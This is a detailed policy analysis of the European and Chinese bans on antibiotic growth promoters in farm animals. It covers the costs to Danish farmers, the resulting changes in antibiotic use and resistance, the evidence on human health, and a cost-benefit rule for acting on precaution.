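Swedish pig farmers gradually replaced olaquindox with zinc oxide, which at high doses prevents diarrhoea after weaning about as well. Sweden approved it for piglet feed in 1992, at 2,000 mg of zinc per kg. The authorities meant this as a stopgap until farmers had better ways to prevent the disease. But pigs excrete most of the zinc they eat, and it builds up in soil that farmers fertilise with manure. By 1997 the Board of Agriculture was considering phasing out zinc oxide.

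In 1998 Sweden began requiring a prescription for feed with more than 250 mg of zinc oxide per kg. The ministry estimated that by September of that year about 85 per cent of piglets reached the fattening unit without having received either antibiotics or zinc oxide. Greko put the total fall in zinc oxide use since the mid-1990s at more than 90 per cent. Other countries took much longer to give it up, and the EU did not end the medicinal use of zinc oxide in piglet feed until June 2022. Zinc oxide had raised no question of resistance when farmers adopted it as a substitute, but it had since become an environmental problem.

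Chicken producers kept using ionophores, a group of coccidiostats that includes monensin, salinomycin and narasin. Ionophores help prevent necrotic enteritis both by suppressing *C. perfringens*, the bacterium that causes it, and by controlling coccidiosis, a parasitic disease that makes chickens more vulnerable to it. Sweden's success with chickens therefore depended partly on drugs that the ban left in use. Doctors do not use ionophores, so relying on them is much less worrying for human medicine than prescribing virginiamycin.

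Sweden's figure of 20 tonnes for antibiotics in 1996 does not include drugs against coccidiosis, of which it used about 13.5 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. The law required a veterinary prescription for these drugs, but in 1995 prescriptions covered only about 65 per cent of the amount sold. The commission concluded that at least one feed mill had been supplying them without prescriptions.

### What the change cost in Denmark

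Denmark gave up growth promoters partly through bans and partly by agreement within the industry. After the government banned avoparcin and virginiamycin, producers of cattle, broilers and slaughter pigs stopped using the rest in February 1998, and piglet producers followed during 1999. In November 2002 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought ten experts to Foulum, Denmark, to review the results, and it published their conclusions in *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003).

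The panel was international and included economists and animal scientists, but it worked for only two days, after a symposium, and got most of its data from the Danish experts who had run the programme. One member was Wierup, whose review had supplied the Swedish results. The panel warned that national averages could hide serious problems on individual farms.

The panel put the net cost of the withdrawal at 7.75 Danish kroner (€1.04) per pig, which raised the cost of producing a pig by just over 1 per cent. Denmark had about 13,500 pig producers and raised 22.5 million pigs a year, so the total was about 174 million kroner, or roughly €1,700 for an average farm. For chickens, the panel found no net cost. Broilers needed slightly more feed for the same growth (feed efficiency fell by 2.3 per cent), but farmers saved about as much by not buying growth promoters. The panel could not attribute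 any change in deaths or weight gain to the withdrawal.

A model of the whole Danish economy produced somewhat larger figures. It predicted that the withdrawal would leave pig production about 1.4 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and poultry production 0.4 per cent higher, because the two industries compete for feed, labour and customers. The loss to the economy would reach 363 million kroner by 2010, or 0.03 per cent of gross domestic product. These figures are predictions based on an assumed rise in costs, not measurements. Danish pork production kept growing after the withdrawal, which is consistent with the model, because the predicted fall was relative to production without the withdrawal.

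The estimate per pig is probably too low, because it leaves out the cost of altering buildings and production systems. The panel could not measure this cost but acknowledged that it might have been substantial for some producers. In Sweden, these changes seem to have been the main long-term remedy for diarrhoea in piglets, so the estimate omits one of the most important expenses. But better buildings last for years and help to prevent other diseases, so it would be wrong to attribute their whole cost to the ban.

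Dr Kjeldsen, a Danish pig specialist, estimated a similar average cost of about $1.10 per pig but described a rougher transition, according to The Pig Site's *Danish Weaner Producers Struggle with Loss of Antibiotics as Growth Promoters* (2003). Some producers told him of catastrophic losses and others of no significant effect. He said piglet farms had still not regained their earlier productivity three years after the withdrawal. He thought better management, such as keeping fewer pigs in each pen and rationing their feed after weaning, could repair most of the damage.

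Part of this loss would have happened anyway. In 1999 olaquindox and carbadox made up most of the growth promoters that Danish piglets ate, and they were the only ones that worked well against the *E. coli* that caused much of the diarrhoea. The EU withdrew both that year because they might poison people who handled them. The WHO panel concluded that Danish farmers would have needed a new way to control the disease even without their voluntary ban. So restricting growth promoters to prevent resistance cost less than the Danish programme as a whole, although nobody has worked out how much less.

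The chicken industry had prepared for more disease than occurred. It set up a fund to compensate producers for losses from necrotic enteritis and taught them to recognise the disease. In the first year veterinarians diagnosed it in 25 of 1,700 flocks, up from one or two a year previously, and treated it with about 24 kg of antibiotic. The industry paid out only 15 per cent of the fund. As in Sweden, ionophores probably prevented many more cases. When researchers in Denmark and elsewhere replaced ionophores with vaccines against coccidiosis, severe outbreaks of necrotic enteritis followed.

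### Danish antibiotic use before and after

Denmark recorded growth promoters and medicines separately, so its figures show how far medicines replaced growth promoters. The totals below are sums of the panel's figures, in tonnes of active substance.

| Year | Growth promoters | Treatment and prevention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 79.3 | 53.4 | 132.7 |
| 1994 | 115.8 | 89.9 | 205.7 |
| 1996 | 105.5 | 48.0 | 153.5 |
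| 1998 | 49.3 | 57.3 | 106.6 |
| 1999 | 12.3 | 61.9 | 74.2 |
| 2000 | about 0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| 2002 | about 0 | 94.3 | 94.3 |

The WHO panel stressed that total use had fallen by 54 per cent between 1994 and 2001, and that therapeutic use had only returned to its 1994 level. This is correct, but use of both medicines and growth promoters peaked in 1994. Between 1996, the last year in the table before farmers began the general withdrawal, and 2002, total use fell by 39 per cent while prescription use almost doubled. By weight, the extra medicines replaced 44 per cent of the growth promoters.

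The withdrawal did not cause all of that increase. Prescribing was already rising before piglet producers stopped using growth promoters, and Denmark was producing more pigs. The figures up to 1994 may also be incomplete, and those from 2001 include medicines for farmed fish. The timing still suggests that the withdrawal was a main cause. Researchers followed about 120 farms from 1998 to 2000. When the farms stopped giving growth promoters to newly weaned pigs, treatment of those pigs rose from about 0.8 to 1.5 daily doses per pig per month, and it was still at that level a year later. Among slaughter pigs on the same farms, treatment doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 daily doses and then fell back within a year.

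Totals by weight also don't reflect that some antibiotics work at much lower doses than others. In 1996 Danish pigs ate enough tylosin as a growth promoter for about 350 million daily treatment doses. In 2000 veterinarians prescribed about 50 million, so treatment had replaced only about a seventh of the earlier use. Before the withdrawal, most pigs and broilers probably received antibiotics for most of their lives. In 2001 the average pig received them for 7.9 days out of about 170, and the average broiler for less than half a day (excluding ionophores).

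Farmers had thus replaced long exposure of nearly all animals with short courses for some. But they now relied more on tetracyclines, penicillins and macrolides, which doctors also use, and gave them at higher doses. We cannot judge from the tonnage how much this reduced resistance. In the Netherlands, sales of antibiotics for treating animals also grew while the EU was phasing out growth promoters, but the net reduction in total use was less clear. Those sales fell sharply only after the government set reduction targets at the end of the 2000s.

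### Preventive use and the rules of 2022

The 2006 ban prohibited antibiotics only when they were used to promote growth, so a veterinarian could still prescribe one to stop healthy pigs from falling ill, and the pigs would grow faster too. Sweden closed most of this gap with guidelines, advice and close monitoring of sales, none of which the EU ban required.

The EU addressed the problem in Regulation 2019/6 on veterinary medicines, which has applied since 28 January 2022. It forbids farmers to use antibiotics routinely or as a way to make up for poor hygiene, inadequate care or bad farm management. A veterinarian may prescribe an antibiotic for prevention only in exceptional cases, for an individual animal, when the risk of infection is very high and the consequences are likely to be severe. If some animals in a group are ill, the veterinarian may treat the others as well, but only if the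 disease is likely to spread and no suitable alternative exists.

These rules regulate the circumstances in which antibiotics are used as well as the purpose, so they are harder to evade than the 2006 ban. They are also harder to enforce, because an inspector has to judge whether a farm's hygiene is poor or a risk is very high. In *AMR Awareness Week*, the campaigner Nunan (2026) sees little evidence that countries are properly applying the rule on poor hygiene and husbandry.

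Sales of veterinary antibiotics in Europe halved over the 12 years of the EU's earlier monitoring scheme, according to the Federation of Veterinarians of Europe's *What gets measures gets managed* (2025). The decline began around 2010, after the last growth promoters had left the market, so it reflects reduced use for treatment and prevention and was separate from the bans. Most of it came before the new regulation applied.

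Since then the trend has weakened. EU sales for food-producing animals rose by 5.1 per cent in 2024, while the total weight of the animals stayed about the same, according to the veterinary association UEVP's *New data released on sales of veterinary antimicrobials*. The increase may come from stockpiling or disease outbreaks, and one year of data is too little to tell. The next annual survey, announced in the European Medicines Agency's *New report provides first EU-level analysis of antimicrobial use by animal species* (7 December 2026), also reported a recent increase in sales. In Britain, now outside the EU, sales rose by 2 per cent in 2025 to 15.9 mg per kg of livestock, which was still 56 per cent below the 2014 level, according to EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026).

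### Who paid, and competition from abroad

Pig farmers paid most of the measurable cost, and those with old buildings or poor hygiene paid more. Manufacturers lost the market for growth promoters, although those that also sold veterinary medicines could recover some of the lost sales as prescriptions rose. Consumers probably noticed very little, since a 1 per cent rise in the cost of producing a pig adds less than 1 per cent to the price of a pork chop.

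Danish farmers could not easily pass their costs on, because they exported more than four-fifths of their pork and, until 2006, competitors elsewhere in the EU could still use the remaining growth promoters. Acting alone was easier for the Danish industry because two farmer-owned slaughterhouse cooperatives handled 95 per cent of the pigs, so it could hold nearly all its members to the same rule. The growth of Danish production after 1999 shows that an exporting country could bear a cost of this size without driving its producers out of business, but it does not show that the same would be true of a measure that raised costs by 10 or 20 per cent.

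The United States, where growth promoters were still legal, complained about the EU's bans in 1999. But the bans did not yet cover imported meat, so they put European farmers at a disadvantage rather than American ones.

The regulation of 2022 closed that gap in principle, but the EU took years to put it into practice. Producers may not use antimicrobial medicines to promote growth or increase yield (Whitworth 2026, *Brazil expects EU poultry exports to resume after audit*), and an exporting country has to show that its farms comply. In May 2026 the EU removed Brazil from its list of countries that had shown this (The Brussels Times 2026, *EU decides to suspend imports of Brazilian meat from Thursday*). On 3 September it suspended imports of Brazilian beef, poultry, fish and honey worth about $1.8 billion a year (Santos 2026, *EU Formally Bans Brazilian Meat From September Over Antimicrobial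 Rules*).

The suspension did not require proof that any shipment had made anyone ill or even contained resistant bacteria. Brazil had to supply the missing assurance, much as the manufacturers of growth promoters had to after 1998. It has done so for some products. By 22 October, after an audit, the EU was planning to readmit Brazilian chicken and honey but not beef, according to *EU Plans Brazil Chicken Return After 7 Weeks* (The Rio Times, 2026).

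## What happened to resistance and human health

After the bans, resistance to the withdrawn drugs fell steeply in Danish chickens and, after a delay, in Danish pigs. Healthy Germans became less likely to carry vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE). No one has yet proved that fewer patients fell ill. The evidence is strong for animals, weaker for healthy people and very limited for patients, but both sides in the debate tend not to distinguish between these results.

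### What kind of experiments the bans were

Researchers mostly had to compare the same country before and after a ban, because no government left some farms on growth promoters for comparison. Other things were also changing in those years.

| Withdrawal | Measurements | Comparison group | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, all growth promoters, 1986 | No comparable data from before the ban | None | Hygiene, housing and prescribing |
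| Denmark, avoparcin, 1995 | Yearly samples from animals, starting in 1995 | None, though pigs and chickens responded differently | Farmers used more of the other growth promoters |
| Denmark, virginiamycin and the rest, 1998–1999 | Yearly samples before and after | None | Several drugs went at about the same time, and treatment increased |
| Germany, avoparcin, 1996 | Surveys of poultry meat and healthy people, 1994–1997 | None | The whole EU banned avoparcin in 1997 |
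| China, colistin, 2017 | Surveys of animals and people | Usually none | China banned other growth promoters in 2020 |

Denmark has the best data because it set up a national monitoring programme, DANMAP, in September 1995. *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007) reviews the programme's first 11 years. Its co-authors include Wegener and Aarestrup, who had favoured the bans. Slaughterhouse staff take samples from healthy animals, and laboratories test one randomly chosen isolate of each kind of bacterium per sample. The programme began four months after Denmark banned avoparcin, so its first avoparcin figures are slightly too late to be a true baseline. It had more than two years of virginiamycin data from before that drug was banned.

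### Danish chickens

In 1995 nearly 73 per cent of the *Enterococcus faecium* isolates from Danish broilers were resistant to avoparcin. By 2000 the figure was just over 5 per cent, according to The Pig Site's *Farm antibiotics and bacterial resistance rates in food animals*, a summary of a paper by Danish researchers. Avoparcin resistance was below 3 per cent in 2005. Virginiamycin resistance fell more slowly, from over 66 per cent in 1998, the year of the Danish ban, to under 40 per cent in 2000. The panel that WHO brought to Denmark in 2002 found similar declines in resistance to avilamycin.

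These large changes followed the withdrawal of each drug. Better hygiene or a change in sampling could also have lowered resistance, but then it should have fallen in other bacteria too, and it did not fall in *E. coli* from the same kinds of animals. Most growth promoters hardly affect *E. coli*, so this difference is consistent with the withdrawals having caused the decline in enterococci. The comparison is rough because farmers were also giving pigs more of the medicines that do act on *E. coli*, but it makes a general improvement in Danish farming a poor explanation.

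### Why resistance lingered in pigs

The avoparcin ban also applied to pigs, but VRE hardly declined in Danish pigs for several years. Between 15 and 20 per cent of their *E. faecium* isolates remained resistant to avoparcin.

Nearly all the VRE in Danish pigs belonged to a single strain. Its *vanA* genes, which make it resistant to avoparcin and vancomycin, were on the same mobile piece of DNA as *erm*(B), which makes it resistant to tylosin and the other macrolides. Farmers were still feeding pigs a lot of tylosin, which favoured the strain because of *erm*(B) and so preserved *vanA* as well.

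Pig producers gave up growth promoters in 1998 and 1999. Total use of tylosin in pigs, including for treatment, fell from about 73,000 kg in 1996 to 9,100 kg in 2001. Resistance to erythromycin, the related human medicine, fell from 80 per cent of *E. faecium* isolates in 1997 to under 20 per cent. VRE in pigs also declined significantly, but not until 1999 and 2000. In chickens, whose VRE belonged to many different strains, resistance had fallen sooner.

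The timing and the genetics support the same explanation, though nobody tested it by giving tylosin to some herds and withholding it from others. The Danish programme's most useful finding for policy was that a ban on one drug can fail for years because farmers are still using another. When legislators applied the worry about linked genes to the last four growth promoters in 2003, it was largely conjectural for those drugs, but tylosin was by then a real example of the problem.

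The withdrawal of tylosin also affected a bacterium that makes people ill. *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* reports that macrolide resistance in *Campylobacter coli* from Danish pigs fell from 66 per cent in 1998 to 20 per cent in 2005. Resistance then varied between 10 and 20 per cent without falling further.

### Where VRE persisted or came back

VRE became rare among the enterococci in Danish chickens but did not disappear. Fifteen years after the ban, researchers still found VRE in 47 per cent of broiler samples when they used a growth medium containing vancomycin, which lets only resistant bacteria multiply and so makes even a few cells detectable. Among DANMAP's random isolates, the figure was about 2 per cent. The figures differ because many flocks carried a few resistant cells among a large majority of susceptible ones. The ban had therefore greatly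 reduced VRE in chickens, but enough remained for it to become common again if farmers returned to a drug that favoured it.

Vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE) increased in Swedish broilers even though farmers there had not used avoparcin as a growth promoter for almost twenty years. The share of samples from healthy broilers that contained VRE rose from under 1 per cent in 2000 to over 40 per cent in 2005, according to *Antibiotic Resistance among Gastrointestinal Bacteria in Broilers*. *Significant reduction of vancomycin resistant E. faecium in the Norwegian broiler population* reports that VRE also remained in broilers in Norway after the country banned avoparcin in 1995, until the industry took further measures against resistant bacteria much later.

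Resistance often slows a bacterium's growth when the drug is absent, so susceptible competitors gradually overtake it. But the slowdown can be very small, and Hoelzer and colleagues note that later mutations can compensate for it. Linked genes or the spread of a successful strain may then keep resistance common. In 2002 the EU court called resistance "virtually irreversible", although most of it had already been reversed in Danish chickens within five years. A country can also acquire VRE without using avoparcin, as happened in Swedish chickens.

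### Carriage in healthy people

The clearest fall in resistance in people was in Germany. Klare, Badstübner and colleagues (1999), in *Decreased incidence of VanA-type vancomycin-resistant enterococci isolated from poultry meat*, tested stool samples from people outside hospitals. They found that 12 per cent carried vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE) in 1994, 6 per cent in 1996 and 3 per cent in 1997. VRE in poultry meat declined over the same period. Germany banned avoparcin in January 1996, so two thirds of the fall in people had occurred by the end of that year. Such a quick effect is possible because people may carry bacteria from food for only a few weeks. But some of the fall could have begun before the ban, and three surveys without a comparison group cannot show how much of it the ban caused.

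Denmark has good data on animals, but its data on people are less informative. From 2002, DANMAP screened 485 healthy volunteers with the more sensitive method and found VRE in at most five samples, or about 1 per cent. That is reassuring, but Denmark had no comparable survey from before the avoparcin ban. A small survey in 1996 had found no VRE in people.

For other drugs, the WHO panel could compare that survey with another in 2002:

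| Bacterium and drug | Resistant in 1996 | Resistant in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| *E. faecium*, quinupristin/dalfopristin (related to virginiamycin) | 7 of 24 | 0 of 19 |
| *E. faecium*, vancomycin | 0 of 24 | 0 of 19 |
| *E. faecalis*, erythromycin (related to tylosin) | 8 of 97 | 10 of 27 |

The fall in resistance to the virginiamycin group looks like a success for the ban, but erythromycin resistance rose. In an exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this unlikely is about 0.012 for the fall and about 0.0007 for the rise, so anyone who accepts the fall on statistical grounds has to accept the rise too. The panel suggested that more treatment of pigs with tylosin might explain the rise. That seems unlikely, because total tylosin use had fallen by 89 per cent and erythromycin resistance in *E. faecalis* from pigs had also fallen. The two surveys may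 have sampled different kinds of people, and the panel was right to call the data sparse.

Danes also ate a lot of imported meat. Hammerum and colleagues report that salmonella from imported food was more often resistant than salmonella from Danish food, so farmers in one country could control only part of its people's exposure to resistant bacteria in food.

### The studies pooled for WHO

WHO later commissioned a much broader review, *Restricting the use of antibiotics in food-producing animals*. Tang, Caffrey and colleagues (2017) looked for every study that compared resistance with and without some restriction on farm antibiotics. They found 181, of which 179 measured resistance in animals and 21 in people. They could pool 81 of the animal studies and 13 of the human ones.

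Most of the differences in animals were between 10 and 15 percentage points. If 50 per cent of bacteria were resistant on unrestricted farms, for example, 35 to 40 per cent would be resistant on restricted ones. The table gives some of the results, and negative numbers mean less resistance under restriction.

| Group | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Enterococci from animals, macrolides | −39 | −56 to −23 |
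| Enterococci from animals, streptogramins | −31 | −46 to −17 |
| Enterococci from animals, vancomycin's class | −22 | −32 to −12 |
| *E. coli* and related bacteria from animals, tetracyclines | −16 | −27 to −5 |
| *E. coli* and related bacteria from animals, quinolones | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| People, all studies | −24 | −42 to −6 |
| Farm workers | −29 | −54 to −4 |
| People with no direct contact with livestock | −9 | −13 to −5 |

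The largest effects in animals were in enterococci and in the drug classes that include tylosin, virginiamycin and avoparcin. This fits the Danish results, but partly because reviews of this kind draw on the same monitoring. Nearly half of the animal studies compared organic farms with conventional ones, and only 36 of the 179 examined bans or reductions imposed from outside the farm. Organic farms also differ in crowding, breeds and feed, so a government cannot use the pooled figures to predict what a ban alone would do.

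The 24-point figure for people needs even more caution. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and in that case the statistical method gives small and large studies almost equal weight. Of the 12 studies (out of 13) that gave a usable difference, three reported falls of 58, 60 and 85 points, while the other nine averaged about 10. The median was 14. Only four of the 21 human studies adjusted adequately for other influences, and the better studies tended to find smaller effects.

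The most relevant estimate for the general public is the 9 points for people who had no direct contact with livestock. It is close to what Klare and colleagues found in Germany, which is unsurprising because theirs is one of the pooled studies. Farm workers seem to benefit more, as expected if contact with animals spreads resistant bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant.

WHO commissioned a second review, *Is antimicrobial administration to food animals a direct threat*, which found the studies too varied to pool. It concluded that limiting antibiotics reduces resistance in animals but did not estimate by how much. Only four of its 93 studies dealt with retail food or people. Both reviews therefore support the claim about animals. Conclusions about people depend much more on how one analyzes a small and uneven set of studies. Most of that evidence concerns the bacteria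 people carry, so it cannot show whether anyone avoided an illness.

### Colistin in China

In 2017 China withdrew colistin as a feed additive, which farmers had been giving to animals to promote growth. Colistin is an old antibiotic that doctors now keep for infections with gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, that resist almost everything else. A gene called *mcr-1* makes bacteria resistant to colistin, and bacteria can pass it to each other on plasmids.

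The share of animal samples or bacteria with the gene then fell by 40 to 80 percentage points, depending on the survey. In some pig populations it fell from over 80 per cent to under 10 per cent. Among people, the share fell from 15 to 20 per cent before the ban to under 5 per cent afterwards.

These results extend the European evidence to *E. coli*, a common cause of urinary and bloodstream infections, whereas the European bans mainly affected enterococci. They also show a decline in people large enough to appear in surveys of the general population and of hospital patients. As in Europe, most of the surveys had no control group, but a fall of this size in both animals and people, so soon after the withdrawal, is hard to attribute to anything else.

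Wider restrictions in China had mixed results. After the country banned the remaining growth promoters in 2020, resistance to erythromycin decreased in *Campylobacter* from pigs, but resistance to gentamicin and florfenicol increased between 2018 and 2021. Farmers may have been using more of these or related drugs for treatment. A ban is likely to reduce resistance only to drugs that animals actually stop receiving, and to other drugs whose resistance genes are linked to the resistance genes for those drugs.

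### Did fewer people fall ill?

In the best-known criticism of the European bans, *The European ban on growth-promoting antibiotics and emerging consequences* (2003), Casewell, Phillips and colleagues argued that the only effect in people attributable to the bans was less resistance in the enterococci of healthy carriers. They called the benefit of the bans "theoretical and political". VRE infections in Europe had meanwhile increased, which they thought was probably because doctors were using more vancomycin against methicillin-resistant staphylococci (MRSA). They added that farmers had lost drugs that kept animals healthy and were treating more animals with antibiotics that doctors also need.

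The Danish data are consistent with what Casewell and colleagues said about patients. The WHO panel acknowledged that resistance to growth promoters had rarely caused clinical problems in Denmark before or after the withdrawal. Trends in Danish hospitals also fit Casewell's explanation. Antibiotic use per day of hospital care rose by 39 per cent between 1997 and 2004, and recorded MRSA cases, including people who carried the bacteria without being ill, rose from 97 in 2000 to 856 in 2005.

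But if hospital prescribing caused the rise in VRE infections, the rise shows only that removing avoparcin was not enough to protect hospitals, as the American epidemic had already suggested. The rise is not evidence that the bans did harm.

Later research on hospital strains explains the timing better. According to a review entitled *Enterococcus faecium*, most hospital outbreaks of VRE begin when a strain already adapted to hospitals acquires vancomycin resistance genes. These strains are typically resistant to ampicillin and spread well among patients taking antibiotics. In 1990s Europe, resistance genes were common in animals and healthy people, but hospitals had few of these strains. Ampicillin-resistant strains began to increase in European hospitals around 2000, and VRE followed, as had happened in the United States about twenty years earlier.

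On this account, VRE infections would probably have risen in Europe with or without avoparcin. The ban may have reduced the supply of *vanA* genes just before strains that could use them became common. But the supply may also have made little difference, because hospital strains can get the genes from one another. Hammerum and colleagues mention an experiment in which a resistance gene passed between enterococci in the human gut. Earlier work had shown this only in animals. The experiment makes the route from farm to hospital more plausible, but it does not show how often bacteria take it.

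Casewell and colleagues were also looking for a reversal, whereas the WHO panel described the main aim as preventing problems from emerging. Suppose a hospital has ten VRE infections a year and would soon have a hundred without a ban. If the ban works, the hospital's records show ten infections a year both before and after it. The records would look the same if the ban was unnecessary and infections would never have increased. Telling these cases apart would require a similar group of countries that had kept using avoparcin while their hospitals changed in the same way, and the EU-wide ban left no such group in the EU.

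This argument is a fair defence against the charge that the bans failed, but it is not evidence that they succeeded. People who use it have to admit that they cannot point to any decline in illness.

Denmark's withdrawal of growth promoters was not followed by the increase that some people had feared in animals carrying salmonella and *Campylobacter*, which cause illness directly. Evans and Wegener (2003), in *Antimicrobial Growth Promoters and Salmonella spp., Campylobacter spp. in Poultry and Swine*, found that salmonella became less common in Danish broilers, pigs and pork after the withdrawal, while *Campylobacter* in broilers did not change. Recorded human salmonella infections fell from 95 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 39 in 2002. The bans deserve little credit for these declines, since the industry was running a vigorous campaign against salmonella at the same time.

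The withdrawal may have had one harmful effect on human infections. Tetracycline resistance increased in *Salmonella* Typhimurium from pigs and from patients who had not reported travelling abroad. The WHO panel thought farmers' greater use of tetracycline for treatment had probably contributed. The consequences for patients were probably small, because Danish doctors no longer treated diagnosed salmonella infections with tetracycline. However, people taking the drug for another reason catch resistant salmonella more easily, so the increase in resistance could have caused some additional illness.

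### How much human resistance comes from farms

The possible benefit to patients depends on how much of the resistance in human infections originates on farms. When the European Commission asked its medicines and food safety agencies for advice on reducing antibiotic use, it stated that farm use affects human health but that nobody could yet quantify the effect. In their answer, *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion* (Murphy, Ricci and colleagues, 2017), the agencies considered it reasonable to assume that lower use would generally reduce resistance in bacteria from animals and food. But countries often introduced several measures at once, which made it hard to tell what had caused a change.

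Five years later, *Quantifying the Relationship between Antibiotic Use in Food-Producing Animals and Antibiotic Resistance* (2022) still described the effect of reducing farm antibiotic use on human carriage of resistant bacteria as uncertain, except for a few combinations of drug and bacterium. It argued that decisions with a large impact on farmers should be based on an estimate of their likely effect, unless governments rely on the precautionary principle to protect the most important medicines. Farmers in poorer countries may depend on antibiotics where sanitation and veterinary care are inadequate, so a restriction that cost Danish pig producers 1 per cent could cost them much more.

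Few studies have directly evaluated government policy. By April 2025, researchers had published about 40 that measured changes in antibiotic use or resistance, and only nine measured resistance in people. Thirty-seven of the studies had no control group. Most reported improvements, but their designs made bias likely, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

American results are more modest than the Chinese ones. California restricted some uses of antibiotics in livestock from 2018, and researchers associated the law with a 7.1 per cent reduction in resistance in people to an important group of cephalosporins, but found no change for three other classes of drug. After the US Food and Drug Administration acted to end the use of medically important antibiotics for growth promotion, researchers who compared bacteria from people and animals found no change in how common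 resistance genes were. The follow-up may have been too short, or a ban on using antibiotics for growth promotion may change little if farmers keep giving similar drugs to prevent disease, as had sometimes happened in Sweden.

A single percentage for farming's share of resistance would hide large differences between bacteria. Most salmonella infections come from food animals, so much of the resistance in salmonella comes from farming. Farms probably also supplied much of the VRE that healthy Europeans carried in the 1990s, but among American patients VRE spread mostly through hospitals. *Agricultural Antibiotics and Human Health* reports that VRE were rare outside American hospitals except in former patients. The fall in *mcr-1* in *E. coli* after China's ban suggests that most of that gene in people had come from farms, but it is weak evidence about *E. coli* resistant to the drugs doctors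 prescribe every day.

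## Whether the bans were justified on what was known

Nobody can show that fewer patients fell ill because of the European bans. This doesn't refute the second premise of the argument from precedent, that governments were right to restrict growth promoters. Insuring a house is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. Whether the governments were right depends on what they could know at the time about the danger, the cost and the chance of learning more.

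People on both sides have judged the bans by what happened later rather than by what was known at the time. Casewell and colleagues cited the later rise in VRE infections as evidence against them. In their chapter on growth promoters in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Edqvist and Knud Børge Pedersen conclude that the Swann committee and the farmers who stopped early "have been vindicated by history". Later research did confirm much of Swann's microbiology, but forecasting resistance well does not settle whether a ban was worth its cost.

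### A rule for deciding before there is proof

A simple rule is to restrict a practice now if

p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability that the practice does harm, H is the size of the harm if it does, s is the share of that harm a ban would prevent, and C is the cost of the ban. The decision-maker has to estimate all four when deciding. Causal proof would push p close to 1, but a ban can be justified under this rule at a much lower p. A ban can also fail the test when harm is certain, if it would prevent very little of that harm.

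Danish pigs give a realistic value for C. The withdrawal cost about €1.04 per pig, or €23.4 million a year for 22.5 million pigs. The other numbers in this example are assumptions:

- Society would pay €2 million to prevent one death, and illness that doesn't kill counts for nothing.
- A ban prevents half the harm.
- If growth promoters do harm Danish patients, they kill 10, 50, 250 or 500 of them a year.

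The break-even probability is C ÷ (H × s). The ban is worth its cost at any probability above this. The last column doubles the cost because the Danish estimate left out the cost of changes to buildings.

| Deaths a year if the practice is harmful (assumed) | Value of the harm | Break-even probability | With double the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €20 million | none: the ban never pays | none |
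| 50 | €100 million | 47% | 94% |
| 250 | €500 million | 9% | 19% |
| 500 | €1,000 million | 5% | 9% |

Drug-resistant bacteria and fungi kill 50,800 Americans a year, according to a government estimate quoted in *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Farm Forward. At that rate, a country of Denmark's size would have about 800 deaths a year from all sources of resistance, including hospitals. Attributing 50 of those deaths to growth promoters is therefore fairly generous, and 500 is hard to believe. To justify a ban, a minister who guessed 50 would have had to be almost half sure that the drugs did harm.

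So a general ban is not easy to justify under this rule. The case for banning a single drug is much stronger, because farmers can switch to another one. If banning one drug cost a tenth as much as a general ban and the drug might cause 50 deaths, the break-even probability would fall from 47 to about 5 per cent.

### What waiting changes

Under the simple rule, the only choices are to ban a drug now or never ban it. Governments can usually also wait for more research and ban the drug later if it proves harmful. Waiting avoids the losses from banning a harmless drug, but people may suffer harm in the meantime, and some of the damage may be impossible to undo.

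Suppose research will settle the matter after T years, within a planning period of N years. Let h be the harm that a ban prevents each year if the drug is harmful (H × s in the simple rule), and let u be the share of later harm that a late ban can no longer prevent. If the government lifts an early ban once research clears the drug, banning now is better than waiting when

p × h × [T + u × (N − T)] > C × T

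If a late ban works as well as an early one, u is zero and the formula reduces to the simple rule. The larger u is, the lower the probability needed to justify acting.

In practice a government may never lift the ban, even if research clears the drug. It then pays for all N years, and the condition becomes

p × {h × [T + u × (N − T)] + C × (N − T)} > C × N

The next table gives break-even probabilities, assuming 250 deaths, ten years of research, a thirty-year planning period and no discounting of future costs.

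| | A late ban works fully (u = 0) | Half the later harm is permanent (u = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Early ban ends if research clears the drug | 9% | 5% |
| Early ban never ends | 24% | 13% |

If the damage would be irreversible, the probability of harm needed to justify a ban roughly halves, as defenders of precaution would expect. But a permanent ban needs more than twice the probability that a truly temporary one does. The EU adopted its 1997 and 1998 bans as temporary measures but never lifted them, so they belong in the bottom row.

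Both formulas assume that research will give an answer. If it never does, T equals N, both reduce to the simple rule, and there is no benefit from waiting.

### The case against the bans

Ian Phillips, Casewell and colleagues published the fullest scientific attack on the bans in a 2004 review, *Does the use of antibiotics in food animals pose a risk to human health?* They accepted that antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in animals and that these bacteria contaminate meat, but they doubted most of the later steps by which the bacteria were supposed to harm people. They argued that adequate cooking kills the bacteria, that animal enterococci seldom settle in the human gut, and that most human resistance comes from human medicine. They also found no correlation between carrying resistant enterococci of possible animal origin and falling ill with resistant strains. They concluded that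 the actual danger seemed small.

Much of this is compatible with what defenders of the bans believed. Edqvist and Pedersen also write that antibiotic use in human medicine is undoubtedly the more important cause of human resistance. A minor cause can still be worth removing if removing it costs little. The argument from cooking is weaker, since some healthy Germans carried VRE anyway, and people can pick up bacteria while handling raw meat. But the review was right that the link between carriers and patients was missing. Its objections lower p and s in the rule but don't bring either to zero. Phillips and colleagues themselves called the low doses used for growth promotion an unquantified hazard, which does not mean a small one.

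Critics of the precautionary principle make a more general charge, that it counts the risks of a product and ignores the risks of banning it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. Marchant and Mossman (2005), in *Arbitrary and Capricious*, bring the charge against the EU courts. They accuse the courts of ignoring both scientific advice and trade-offs between risks in the antibiotic cases. (The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, supported their research.)

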